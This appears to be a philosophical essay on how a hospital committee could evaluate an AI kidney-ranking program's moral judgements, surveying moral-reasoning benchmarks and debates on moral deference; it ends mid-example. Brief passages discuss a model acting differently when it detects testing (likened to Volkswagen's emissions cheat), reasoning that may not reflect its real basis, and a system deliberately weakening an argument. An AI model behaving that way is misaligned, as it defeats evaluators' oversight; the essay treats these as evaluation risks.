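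LaCroix and Luccioni recommend asking how well a system's behaviour matches a stated set of values, and whose values they are. This would make claims about AI systems more honest. A supplier could report that its program ranks patients as 200 local residents did in a survey, but could not justify calling the program "ethical". A patient could still reasonably ask why those 200 people should decide her place in the ranking, which the report would not explain.

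### Cases on which nearly everyone agrees

Dennis and colleagues think that machine ethics researchers have focused too much on dilemmas. People considering whether to use a system mostly want to know whether it has basic moral competence. They want to know, for instance, whether medical software will put a patient's welfare ahead of its maker's sponsorship deals with drug companies, or whether a household robot will interrupt its work to stop a child from falling down the stairs. Researchers can write an answer key for cases like these that hardly anyone will dispute.

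The kidney ranking also contains easy comparisons, even though the members disagree about the ranking as a whole. Suppose these three patients differ only in how long they have waited and how long a graft would probably last:

| Patient | Years on dialysis | Expected years of graft survival |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 6 | 4 |
| Patient A | 2 | 3 |
| Patient B | 1 | 12 |

The woman has waited longer than Patient A, and her graft would also last longer. Anyone who thinks both count in a patient's favour should put her first, however they weigh them. If the program puts Patient A first, the committee knows the program has made a mistake.

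Comparing her with Patient B is harder, because she has waited longer but would benefit for less time. Suppose that members simply add the two considerations together, and let w be the number of years of graft survival that a member thinks should count as much as one year on dialysis. The woman should come first if:

6w + 4 > w + 12

This is true if w is greater than 1.6. If the members' values of w range from 0.5 to 1.5, they disagree about the principle but all put Patient B first. If the values range from 1 to 2, they also disagree about which patient comes first. Members can therefore disagree about a moral principle and still agree on the verdict, and some may discover this only when they do the calculation.

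Forty patients form 780 pairs. The committee's members could judge each pair in a sample separately, without seeing the program's list, and keep the pairs on which they all agreed. If the program ranked any of these pairs in the opposite order, that would be an error by the committee's own standard, and nobody would need to explain the program to find it. The estimates of graft survival would still have to come from a doctor, not from the program.

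Under this method, a program could get every easy pair right and still be wrong about the pairs the members set aside. ETHICS has a similar limit, because its builders tried to leave out cases on which people disagree.

### No worse than the present decision-maker

A hospital could also use a relative standard, which requires only that the program make no more mistakes than the committee that ranks patients now. This standard is useful because the hospital does not have to judge whether every decision is correct.

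Suppose a program and a hospital's current committee each decide which of two patients should come first in 100 pairs, and they agree on 92. They are either both right or both wrong on each of those 92, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the other eight. Reviewers then judge the eight pairs without knowing who made which choice. They all prefer the program's choice in five pairs and the committee's in one, and they disagree about the remaining two. Even if the committee was right about both disputed pairs, the program made three mistakes on these eight and the committee made five. The hospital can conclude that the program did better on this sample without resolving the dispute.

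This would not work if the reviewers disagreed about six of the eight pairs, because the result would then depend on who was right about those six. Under premise 2, there is no shared standard by which the reviewers could determine that.

The comparison can also miss faults that the program and the committee share. A program trained on the committee's old rankings may have learned to penalise patients for missed appointments because the committee did. Both would then make the same mistake in some of the 92 pairs on which they agree, and the program would still count as no worse. The total number of mistakes also doesn't show who is harmed by them. The committee's five mistakes might affect patients across the city, while the program's three all affect patients from one neighbourhood.

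Dennis and colleagues add that the right act for a person may not be the right act for a machine, even in the same circumstances. A hospital might allow a surgeon to make an exception out of compassion but not want a program to make the same exception for thousands of patients. If so, designers should not try to make the program match the surgeon.

### What the committee can settle without an explanation

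Whether the committee needs an explanation depends on which question it is trying to answer:

| Question | Can a standard for verdicts settle it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the list follow the hospital's published points rule? | Yes | Members can apply the rule to the files themselves |
| Is the woman below someone with a weaker claim in every respect? | Yes | Members agree on what counts in a patient's favour |
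| Does the program make fewer mistakes than the present committee? | Sometimes | It depends on how many of their disagreements are about disputed cases |
| Should the woman come before Patient B? | Only if members' weights point the same way | Otherwise they have no shared way to compare waiting with benefit |
| Did the program count her race or address against her? | No | An acceptable list can come from an unacceptable process |
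| Will it rank very unusual patients acceptably? | No | Past verdicts are weak evidence about cases unlike them |

An explanation would help with the last two questions. It would not settle the one about Patient B, because the members could learn that the program used a w of 1.2 and still not know whether 1.2 is right.

Premise 2 is therefore true of fewer cases than it seems to be. People who disagree about moral theory dispute a case in the relevant sense only if they still reach different verdicts after agreeing on the facts and applying their own views to them. The woman's place in the ranking may involve both disputed and undisputed comparisons, since all five members could agree that she belongs above ten of the patients now ranked ahead of her and still disagree about the other twenty-three.

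## Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

The committee's members have no shared standard for deciding whether the woman belongs above the twenty-three patients they disagree about, but they might still agree on how to mark the reasoning behind her ranking. Similarly, philosophy lecturers give equally high marks to two essays with opposite conclusions when both students noticed what mattered and argued carefully. If evaluators could mark AI systems this way, they would have a shared standard even for disputed cases, and premise 2 would matter much less.

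### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. If a program put the woman thirty-fourth because her file was unusually long, and thirty-fourth happened to be a fair place, the program would have performed well without being competent.

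Co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), reports that the researchers think the difference matters because competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A program that ranks people by the length of their files will eventually misplace someone who should come first but has a long file. The article gives organ allocation as an example of a decision for which people should test competence beforehand.

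A language model's good answer to a moral test question may only repeat what somebody else wrote, because models were trained on most of the questions that researchers wrote for humans, along with the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues want new questions on which guessing the expected answer will not work. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, which could happen if an infertile man and his wife used sperm from the man's own father. A model might condemn this because it looks a little like incest, but nobody has had sex with a relative, and the wife is not related to the donor. A competent model would not raise that objection and might discuss what the parents should tell the child.

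Another obstacle is that many features of a situation can affect what is right. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues would therefore vary the details of a single scenario and check whether the model responds to the relevant ones and ignores the rest. They would also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short reply.

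They do not think a clever test can solve the problem of pluralism, which is that moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. They suggest it may take a global effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. People who work together can also disagree, and separate tests for the surgeon and the nurse would not settle which of them the hospital should follow.

### Reasonable verdicts

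*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 studies of language models' moral abilities. Three quarters compared the models' verdicts with a ground truth, usually the answers of experts or paid volunteers. Only 15% assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues think researchers should mostly stop looking for ground truth in ethics, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems.

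They add that combining people's judgements can produce contradictions. Suppose the surgeon ranks three patients in the order P, Q, R, the nurse ranks them Q, R, P, and the ethicist ranks them R, P, Q. Two put P above Q, two put Q above R, and two put R above P. No ranking can agree with the majority on every pair, so no program, however good, could match this committee's majority view.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead expect a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect of each other. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they say a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. People who disagree with such an agent can still predict what it will do and take precautions.

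Someone has to decide what range is acceptable, which is itself a moral judgement, but an easier one. The surgeon and the nurse may disagree about whether the woman should come before Patient B and still agree that putting her last would be unreasonable. Requiring consistency also catches a fault that a range would miss, since a program could keep every patient within the acceptable range and still settle all the close calls against people from one neighbourhood.

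The requirement of adequate reasons is harder to test. About half of the studies asked models to justify their verdicts, but Snoswell and colleagues found none that investigated whether the verdicts were based on those justifications. A model's written reasoning can differ from the reasoning that produced its verdict, so high marks for its reasons may only show that it writes good justifications.

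### Finding what matters in an untidy file

Nearly all the studies in the survey gave models short stories that already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how such stories give the answer away. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, uses verbs like "steal" and "lie", and finishes by asking which of two acts is right. By contrast, a patient's file contains pages of material irrelevant to her claim to a kidney, and nothing in it marks the two bus rides as important.

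Kilov and colleagues gave stories to six models and to members of the public. The models and people had to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, recommend an action, and name any further information they would want. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers to each task and chose the better one.

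The first experiment used 12 published stories, and every model did at least as well as the public on every task. The results imply that a reader would prefer GPT-4o's list of relevant features to a human's about 58% of the time, even though the researchers picked the best human answer for each story but used each model's first answer.

The second experiment used 12 new stories containing irrelevant details. In one, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a family that wants to adopt. The story mentions recent rain, a passing train, and three thin children in worn clothes who try to hug him. His boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never states that the children may need help. On these stories, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features. Readers would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the public's only about 41%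 of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

The two sets of stories differed in more than their irrelevant details, so the results don't establish that such details confuse models. The first set was probably in the models' training data, and the readers were mostly North American for the first set and mostly British for the second. Kilov and colleagues also report that GPT-4o, one of the models that did not fall significantly behind, helped rewrite the new stories. A cleaner experiment would use the same story with and without the rain and the train. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. A hospital could still use the method to check whether a model notices the bus rides before asking how it weighs them.

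### How *MoReBench* marks an answer

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, applies the lecturer's approach on a much larger scale. In some of its 1,000 scenarios an AI system advises a person, and in others it has to act itself. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning, about 23 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each list. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something essential to a good answer to −3 for something that makes an answer harmful or invalid.

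In one scenario, a climbing team in the Himalayas has a last chance to collect data that might help treat oxygen deprivation. Alex, the most reliable climber, is showing early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns credit for considering that Alex's illness could signal danger for the others (+3) and that turning back could cost the team its funding (+2). It loses credit for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague (−3).

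An answer satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding what it describes. Ignoring the minus signs, the score is:

100 × (weight of the satisfied criteria) / (weight of all the criteria)

The climbing scenario has 20 criteria with a total weight of 51. An answer that did everything right except recommend leaving Alex behind would score 48/51, or 94%, and so would an otherwise perfect answer that omitted the danger to the others. Anyone using the benchmark to choose an adviser would need to look at the failed criteria as well as the total.

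The scores do not seem to depend on which side an answer takes. For 30 scenarios, the researchers had experts write careful essays defending opposite conclusions. The two sets of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The main results come from the "thinking" text that 14 models produced before answering.

| What the criteria ask of the reasoning | Average share satisfied |
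|---|---|
| Identify the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Proceed clearly and systematically | 53.6% |
| Explain how the considerations bear on one another | 47.9% |
| Help someone see the options and their implications | 50.1% |
| Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives an average of 41.5% for explaining how considerations bear on one another, but the 14 models' separate figures average 47.9%. The high figure for avoiding harm is less impressive than it looks. In the climbing scenario, both harm-avoidance criteria are penalties, so an empty response would satisfy them.

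Scores had almost no relation to the models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, and smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models write out more of their reasoning and so mention more of what the criteria cover. In a separate set of 150 scenarios, they told the models to reason within one ethical framework. The models satisfied about 65% of the criteria for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, and 57% to 58% for virtue ethics and contractarianism.

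### Zhu and Lazar's reply

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. Lazar co-wrote both *Beyond Verdicts* and *Discerning What Matters*, so he is partly replying to his own side. They mainly object that the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts had to list everything a good answer might include, while the models only had to give their reasoning and a decision, and a sensible adviser doing that would leave out minor points.

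Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task of writing criteria. For each of 100 scenarios, each model wrote its own list of at least 20 criteria, and a judge model decided which of the experts' criteria the list covered. The table compares this coverage with how the models' ordinary answers scored on the experts' criteria.

| Model | Score for its own list | Score for its ordinary answers |
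|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Four small models | 81.2% to 86.2% | 53.5% to 58.4% |

This is good evidence that models can identify many considerations they do not mention. List length may explain part of the result, since longer lists are more likely to cover an expert's point, and in another sample GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per scenario, compared with the experts' 23. But length cannot explain all of it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists were about as long as the experts'.

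The small models' results are harder to interpret. Mistral 7B, an old model that can run on a laptop, covered 85.7% of the experts' criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. But the judge may have accepted vague criteria as covering specific ones. Giving the judge a list that a model wrote for a different scenario could test this. If a list about a climbing expedition covered half of the criteria for a dispute about a school dance, the figures in the table would be much weaker evidence of moral knowledge.

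Zhu and Lazar also blame the wording of the experts' criteria. In one scenario, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. The expert's criterion asks whether the answer "honestly" assesses if a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for a large dog. GPT-5.4's version asks whether the answer considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. The judge decided that the same answer met GPT-5.4's version but not the expert's. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met 89.4% of the models' criteria and 81.4% of the experts'.

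*MoReBench* had told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the proposed changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria. One had required an answer to say that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with no clear way forward. The new version requires it to address the practical implications of refusing. After the rewriting, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

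The original criterion about the therapist seems too narrow. But scores are bound to rise when criteria become easier to meet, and the new criteria hardly distinguish good models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0% on them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Narrow criteria can also be more valuable than general ones. An expert who had noticed the two bus rides might require an answer to mention them. The generality rule could change this to "considers obstacles to attendance", which an answer could meet without mentioning the buses.

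It is also hard to say how well people would do. Zhu and Lazar point out that without a human comparison nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good. The experts' careful essays offer a rough comparison, but *MoReBench* leaves the scale of their scores unclear. If the scores of 0.53 and 0.55 are shares of the total weight, the experts did worse than all 13 models did on the original criteria. But the paper's formula runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale the experts satisfied about 77%, slightly more than the best model. The essays were also limited to about 500 words, which left the experts less room to mention things.

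### Language models as judges

Both papers use models to mark the answers, because no team of philosophers could mark hundreds of thousands of them against separate criteria. Chiu and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-oss-120b, with human experts on 7,176 decisions. It scored at least 76 out of 100 for every group of answers, on a measure that combines false passes and false failures. GPT-5 scored about one point higher but cost 80 times as much.

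The judge's random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of decisions, but a bias towards a certain style does not, and a judge may well favour the style of other models. This matters most for the claim that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the rule, because GPT-5.4 was both the first checker and one of the models whose scores then rose. Zhu and Lazar tested this on 100 scenarios with three judges from different companies. All three rated the experts' criteria as less general than any model's, but they unanimously found that only 23.8% of the experts' criteria broke the rule, compared with 5.8% of the models'. The experts probably did break their own rule more often than the models, but how often depends heavily on the judge. Philosophers who had written none of the criteria could check a sample.

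The choice of text to score can matter even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of 14 models at explaining how considerations bear on one another when *MoReBench* scored its thinking text. It came first of 13 overall when Zhu and Lazar scored its answers against the original criteria. Companies that keep their models' weights private usually show only a summary of the thinking, so the low score may reflect a poor summary.

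### Listing considerations and weighing them

Zhu and Lazar say that moral reasoning includes identifying the relevant facts, seeing why they matter, weighing them against each other, and making a recommendation that fits. Their experiment with lists tests the first two. They accept that a model can write a good list and still give a badly organised answer, and that marking against criteria cannot fully test whether a recommendation follows from the weighing.

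Some of the criteria do concern weighing, and a judge applies them by checking whether an answer explains how the considerations interact and how they support its conclusion. But the judge can do this without deciding whether the weights are any good. Suppose one model counts a year on dialysis as worth half a year of graft survival and puts Patient B first, while another counts it as worth two years and puts the woman first. If both answers mention the same facts and explain their arithmetic, they should get the same mark.

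This is a success for a benchmark that aims to be fair to both sides. A lecturer can also give two opposing essays the same mark, because the marks don't decide who gets a kidney. But the committee has to choose one list. High marks for reasoning would give its members some assurance that the model had not overlooked anything obvious, but they would still have to decide between the woman and Patient B themselves.

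MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks reach different conclusions about the same models because they define moral competence differently. Neither the experts' criteria nor the models' lists directly test competence as Haas and colleagues define it, because a model can mention a consideration that had no effect on its verdict.

### Changing one fact at a time

The committee can test directly whether a consideration affects the verdict by varying the woman's file, as Haas and colleagues propose. Suppose the ranking program is a language model whose output varies a little from run to run. The members first run the original file twenty times to see how much her place moves by chance. Then they change one fact, run the new file twenty times, and restore the fact before changing another. They write down beforehand whether each change ought to matter. Their invented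 results might look like this:

| Change to the woman's file | Should it matter? | Her place over twenty runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 32nd to 36th |
| Expected graft survival rises from 4 to 14 years | Yes | 7th to 10th |
| Her last check-up was on a Tuesday, not a Monday | No | 32nd to 36th |
| Missed appointments fall from 5 to 0 | Members disagree | 11th to 14th |

The program responds to the expected life of the graft, as it should, and ignores the day of the week. Real models may do worse. Zhu and Lazar cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

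The missed appointments matter a lot, but the table does not show why. The program may be treating them as a fault that makes her less deserving, or it may be using them to predict that she will forget the drugs that stop her body from rejecting a new kidney. Some members would accept the second as a medical reason. To find out, the members could leave the five missed appointments in the file and add a pharmacy record showing that she has never missed a dose. If she rises to about twelfth, the program was probably using the appointments to predict whether she would take the drugs. If she stays near thirty-fourth, that explanation looks unlikely, and the members can test another by adding a letter about the two bus rides.

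Testing with varied cases reveals some of the considerations that produced the ranking without anyone inspecting the model's internals, so it meets the demand in premise 3 and does not refute it. The members worked out for themselves how the missed appointments affected the ranking, so premise 4 is true only if "explanation" includes what evaluators discover by experiment. A hospital that wants to judge its program may need the right to rerun it on altered files more than it needs the program to explain itself.

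The method has practical difficulties. If the members change the woman's years on dialysis from six to one, but a doctor's letter in the file still mentions six, the program may react to the contradiction. Considerations can also work in combination. Suppose the program penalises missed appointments only for patients who live outside the city centre. Members who ran the test on a patient from the centre would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that missed appointments never count. With twenty facts there are only 20 single changes to try, but 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

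A system might also recognise that somebody is testing it. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A language model that receives eighty nearly identical files in one afternoon has a similar clue, whether or not anyone designed it to behave differently during tests.

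The hospital could hide its tests in ordinary work, as the researchers did. Each week it could add one altered file to the real queue, then remove the invented patient from the list before anyone acted on it. The program would then be less likely to distinguish a test from a real case. But a year of this would give the committee only fifty-two results, and some real patients would still be unlike anyone in the tests.

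## Accepting a moral answer one cannot check

No matter how the committee tests its program, some patients will be unlike anyone in the tests, and the members will have to decide whether to rely on the program for them. Under premise 3, they may do so only if they know which considerations produced its rankings. But people rely on doctors, engineers and weather forecasters without knowing which considerations led to their conclusions, and they are usually right to. Anyone who defends premise 3 for moral answers has to explain why those answers are different.

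### Trust by track record

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should judge an AI system by its tested accuracy, even if no one can explain how it works. He thought medicine already treats some drugs this way, and Babic and colleagues say the same of paracetamol.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, makes a similar argument about people. A patient would need something like a specialist's training to follow the specialist's reasoning fully, so the specialist is a black box to the patient. Ross thinks people want transparency mostly as a sign of trustworthiness, and that they can find other signs. For example, licensing boards examine doctors and can strike them off. A layperson can also see that independent experts tend to reach the same conclusions, even without understanding those conclusions.

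Ross sets three conditions for using an opaque system where it could harm people, adapted from the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when to defer to experts. They are that neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, that no transparent model could do it as well, and that nobody could explain the system in the time available. The kidney program would probably fail the first condition, since five people can read forty files. Ross accepts that many systems already in use would fail it too.

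Ross also admits that AI's history is too short to show which ways of certifying it work, and tentatively suggests measuring that history in training epochs instead of years. Epochs are a poor substitute because each one is another pass through the same training data, while a surgeon with twenty years' experience has treated thousands of new patients.

The comparison with experts does work for some of the kidney program's outputs, such as its forecast that the woman's graft will last four years. The hospital can record such forecasts and later compare them with how long the grafts lasted. If grafts with a four-year forecast last about four years, the hospital has good reason to trust the forecasts, even if nobody knows what the program based them on, so premise 3 is false of outputs like these.

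Disputed rankings cannot build up a track record in this way. Later events do not show whether the rankings were right, and if premise 2 is true, the members have no shared standard for judging them. Ross does not claim that a track record could replace moral judgement, and wants people to stay involved partly to make value judgements in particular cases.

### How much weight a reliable answer deserves

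Even if the program had a good record on some kind of moral question, the members would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed with it.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that people should set their own reasons aside when they defer to a human authority. Applied to AI, the argument is that if a program is right more often than they are, mixing in their own opinions can only make their answers worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this AI preemptionism and rejects it. He thinks an AI's output should be one reason among others, although often a strong one.

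Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that the program is right about 90% of two-way choices, each member is right about 70%, and they make their mistakes independently. If one member disagrees with the program, the chance that it is right falls to 79%, so she should still follow it, but with less confidence. If two members disagree, the chance falls to 62%. If three do, it falls to 41%, so they should overrule the program, which they could not know to do if they had set their own views aside.

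Lange thinks users should defer to a reliable system by default but hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the area where people have tested the system, the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system probably did not consider. In the last case, the committee might have a letter about the two bus rides that the program never received. Lange also warns that an AI gives few signs of doubt, so users may assume it has already considered their reasons.

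This is sensible advice for reading X-rays, which is closer to what Lange has in mind. For disputed moral questions, nobody can supply the 90% or the 70%, because there is no agreed way to measure reliability. The four exceptions are still useful to the committee there, but deferring by default depends on those figures.

### Who vouches for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, doubt that machines can give advice in the ordinary sense. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it. Most writers on the question think machines cannot be morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if this is right, machines cannot assert anything either, so their outputs are not testimony.

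Sparrow and Flenady borrow Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not made a claim that it could defend. They think AI outputs are similar, so a person has to vouch for them. A surgeon who defends the ranking by saying that it came from the machine excuses herself without justifying the ranking.

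The person who vouches may not need a complete explanation of the system. Sparrow and Flenady suggest it can be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have seen the machine perform reliably over time. This is another reason to doubt premise 3 as a general rule.

Their argument better supports the conclusion that somebody must answer for the ranking than the conclusion that nobody should believe it. If a parrot is never wrong about red, its saying "red" is excellent evidence that something is red, whether or not anyone can blame the parrot. But people can check the parrot by looking at what it is looking at, and the committee has no similar way to check the program's disputed rankings. A surgeon who vouches for them can compare them only with her own view of what is fair, which the nurse has no more reason to accept than before.

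### The case against moral deference

Moral deference is believing a moral claim because someone else says so, without seeing the reasons for it. Many philosophers find it troubling even when the adviser is reliable. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, points out that nobody minds if you trust a friend to calculate the tip, but trusting the friend to work out whether a war is just seems different. Fileva concludes that moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent", meaning that it needs a special reason, which people sometimes have.

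The best-known explanation of what is wrong with accepting a moral answer one cannot check comes from Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*. She grants that a person can gain moral knowledge by being told, but thinks morality also calls for understanding, which consists of six abilities. People who understand why a moral claim is true can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and they can do both in similar cases.

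Suppose a reliable adviser tells the nurse only that the woman should come before Patient B. The nurse may then know that this is true, but she will have to ask again when a new patient arrives who has spent five years on dialysis instead of six.

Hills also thinks that acting on such advice lacks moral worth. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a third, who does it only because somebody told him it was right. He means well, but he is not responding to what makes the act right. Hills thinks a virtuous person is a "moral compass" and does not need to consult someone else. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* traces the idea to Aristotle, who compared such a person to a carpenter's rule.

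Other philosophers reject parts of this account. Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it acts for a good reason, and that acting on moral advice can be just as worthy. Fileva objects that people often trust their own moral intuitions without understanding them. Hardly anyone can say exactly why diverting a trolley seems better than pushing a stranger in front of it, but few think they must give up the intuition until they can.

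Robert Howell, whose view Hills summarises, thinks the problem is one of character. In a virtuous person, beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who gives to the poor only because a friend says it is right may feel nothing for them, and the belief may be unconnected to anything else he thinks. Hills replies that a belief acquired from a friend can fit with the rest of a person's character, and that trusting a good adviser may be how the person starts to become more generous.

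These criticisms are mostly about the person who defers and leave open whether the answer is right. In *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blogger replies to Hills that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. Hills herself accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, though he could not see why.

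David Enoch's defence of deference starts from the people a mistake would harm. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, finds this argument especially compelling. If you reasonably believe that someone else is better placed to get a moral question right, insisting on your own judgement can be reckless. Suppose a doctor allocating the last intensive-care bed wrongs 15 patients in every 100 when she decides alone, and would wrong only 5 if she followed an adviser. By deciding alone she exercises her moral understanding, but she also wrongs ten more patients in every 100, and it is hard to see how she could justify that to them.

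Knutzen suggests, as a compromise, that forming a moral belief because someone told you is often acceptable, but continuing to hold it for that reason alone is worse. There is nothing wrong with still believing, twenty years later, that Arctic foxes range a certain distance because a friend told you so. But if her word is still your only reason for believing that hunting them to extinction is wrong, you have failed to make that belief your own. A committee that must allocate a kidney today might therefore follow a good adviser, then spend the next month trying to understand the advice.

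None of this supports premise 3 as directly as it may seem to. Hills wants people to grasp the reasons that make a verdict right, so she is asking for a justification. The nurse could get one from the program, a colleague or a book, and she would understand the verdict just as well if those reasons had played no part in the program's calculation.

### The credentials problem

Enoch's argument applies only to people who reasonably believe that their adviser is more reliable than they are. The philosopher Michael Cholbi doubts that people who need a moral expert can ever identify one. He calls this the credentials problem, and it can be set out in four steps:

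1. People need a moral expert only for questions they cannot answer well themselves.
2. To recognise an expert on those questions, they would have to tell whether the expert's answers were correct.
3. People who cannot answer the questions well cannot tell whether somebody else has.
4. Therefore people who need a moral expert cannot recognise one.

Cholbi considers adding the requirement that a moral expert be moved to follow her own advice, but thinks that non-experts still could not use it to identify one, because a fanatic may live by his principles more strictly than anyone.

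Step 2 is false in fields where results are visible. A cancer patient who cannot assess a surgeon's decisions can still ask how many of the surgeon's patients survived. Ethics has no comparable figures and no licensing board.

Hills points out that people need only someone with the experience and good judgement to be right about the question they face, not someone who is right about everything. A nurse who has worked on a dialysis ward for thirty years knows what six years of treatment does to people, which is a good reason to consult her. But her experience helps more in judging how bad the wait was than in judging how much it should count against a longer-lasting graft.

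Fileva thinks most of us know people who are wiser than we are about at least some moral matters. If so, step 3 must be too strong, and an example suggests why. You want to hide a mistake at work, a friend tells you to admit it, and a year later you can see that she was right. You could recognise the right answer afterwards even though you could not have found it on your own at the time. If that happens often enough, you have a reason to listen to her next time.

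### Ways to recognise a better adviser

The program's success on pairs of patients where all the members agree may show very little about the disputed pairs, so the committee may not be able to extrapolate from easy cases. Suppose the program correctly ranks 300 pairs in which one patient has waited longer and would also benefit for longer. A program that treats a year on dialysis as worth one week of graft survival would get all 300 right, and so would one that treats it as worth ten years. The committee therefore can't use these pairs to find out how the program weighs time on dialysis against graft survival, which is what the members disagree about.

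Cases that begin as hard and become easy would be more informative. The members could write down their first verdicts on 50 difficult pairs and have the program rank the same pairs, without looking at its answers until the end. They would then spend a month talking to patients and arguing, and keep the pairs on which they ended up agreeing. Suppose they agreed on 30 pairs, and the program had matched the final verdict on 26 of them, while the typical member's first verdict had matched on 17. The members would then have some evidence that the program reaches the conclusions they would reach with more thought. But they would learn nothing about the 20 pairs on which they still disagreed, and if reflection leads all of them to a wrong verdict, a program that makes the same mistake will score well.

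Another approach is to build several models with different designs and training data and see whether they agree. Ross thinks there may be no better way to establish that an opaque model is trustworthy. If three systems each get 80% of two-way choices right and make their mistakes independently, a verdict they all agree on is right 98.5% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time. Language models from different companies have learned from much of the same writing, so they may agree on a moral question because they all learned the same common human opinion.

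An adviser can also offer an argument. If the members understand it and find it convincing after careful thought, they no longer need to know whether the adviser is an expert. Fileva compares such testimony to a ladder that people kick away once they have climbed it. This avoids the credentials problem if the members can tell a good argument from one that merely persuades them. In experiments, ChatGPT's advice moved people both towards and away from pushing the stranger, which suggests that people often cannot tell the difference.

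A simple precaution is to ask the system for its best argument on each side and have committee members read the arguments in different orders. If half the committee decides that waiting time should count for more and half that it should count for less, depending on which argument they read last, then their being convinced is not evidence of anything. It is at least some evidence if nearly all of them agree regardless of the order. This precaution would not be enough against a system that could predict each member's reaction and had deliberately written one of the arguments badly.

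### Proofs that nobody has understood

People can sometimes check the work of an adviser more capable than they are. Duede and Davey point out that a mathematician can rely on a proof no human could read if a transparent proof-checker accepts it.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the author's reputation and eloquence make no difference. A mathematician using Lean still has to trust the kernel and make sure it checked the statement she had in mind, but that statement may fit on one page even if the proof would fill a thousand.

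A hospital's engineers could use Lean to prove that the program never breaks the points rule. But to prove that the woman ought to come before Patient B, they would need a premise about how much a year on dialysis should count. Lean would correctly certify both a proof that started from the surgeon's number and one that started from the nurse's, but each of them would accept only the proof that used their own number.

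Mathematicians also have to start from axioms, but they largely agree on them, and most of the difficulty is in the steps that follow. In the dispute over Patient B, the steps are simple arithmetic, but the members disagree about the starting point and can't use a proof-checker to choose one.

### Two machines that condemn slavery

Being unable to check a machine's moral answers matters most if its moral view is better than that of the people evaluating it. Suppose almost everyone in a city accepts slavery. The city's judges want a machine to advise the courts, and they test several on a hundred cases with agreed answers. In one case, a man asks whether he may keep a slave he bought at the market, and the agreed answer is yes.

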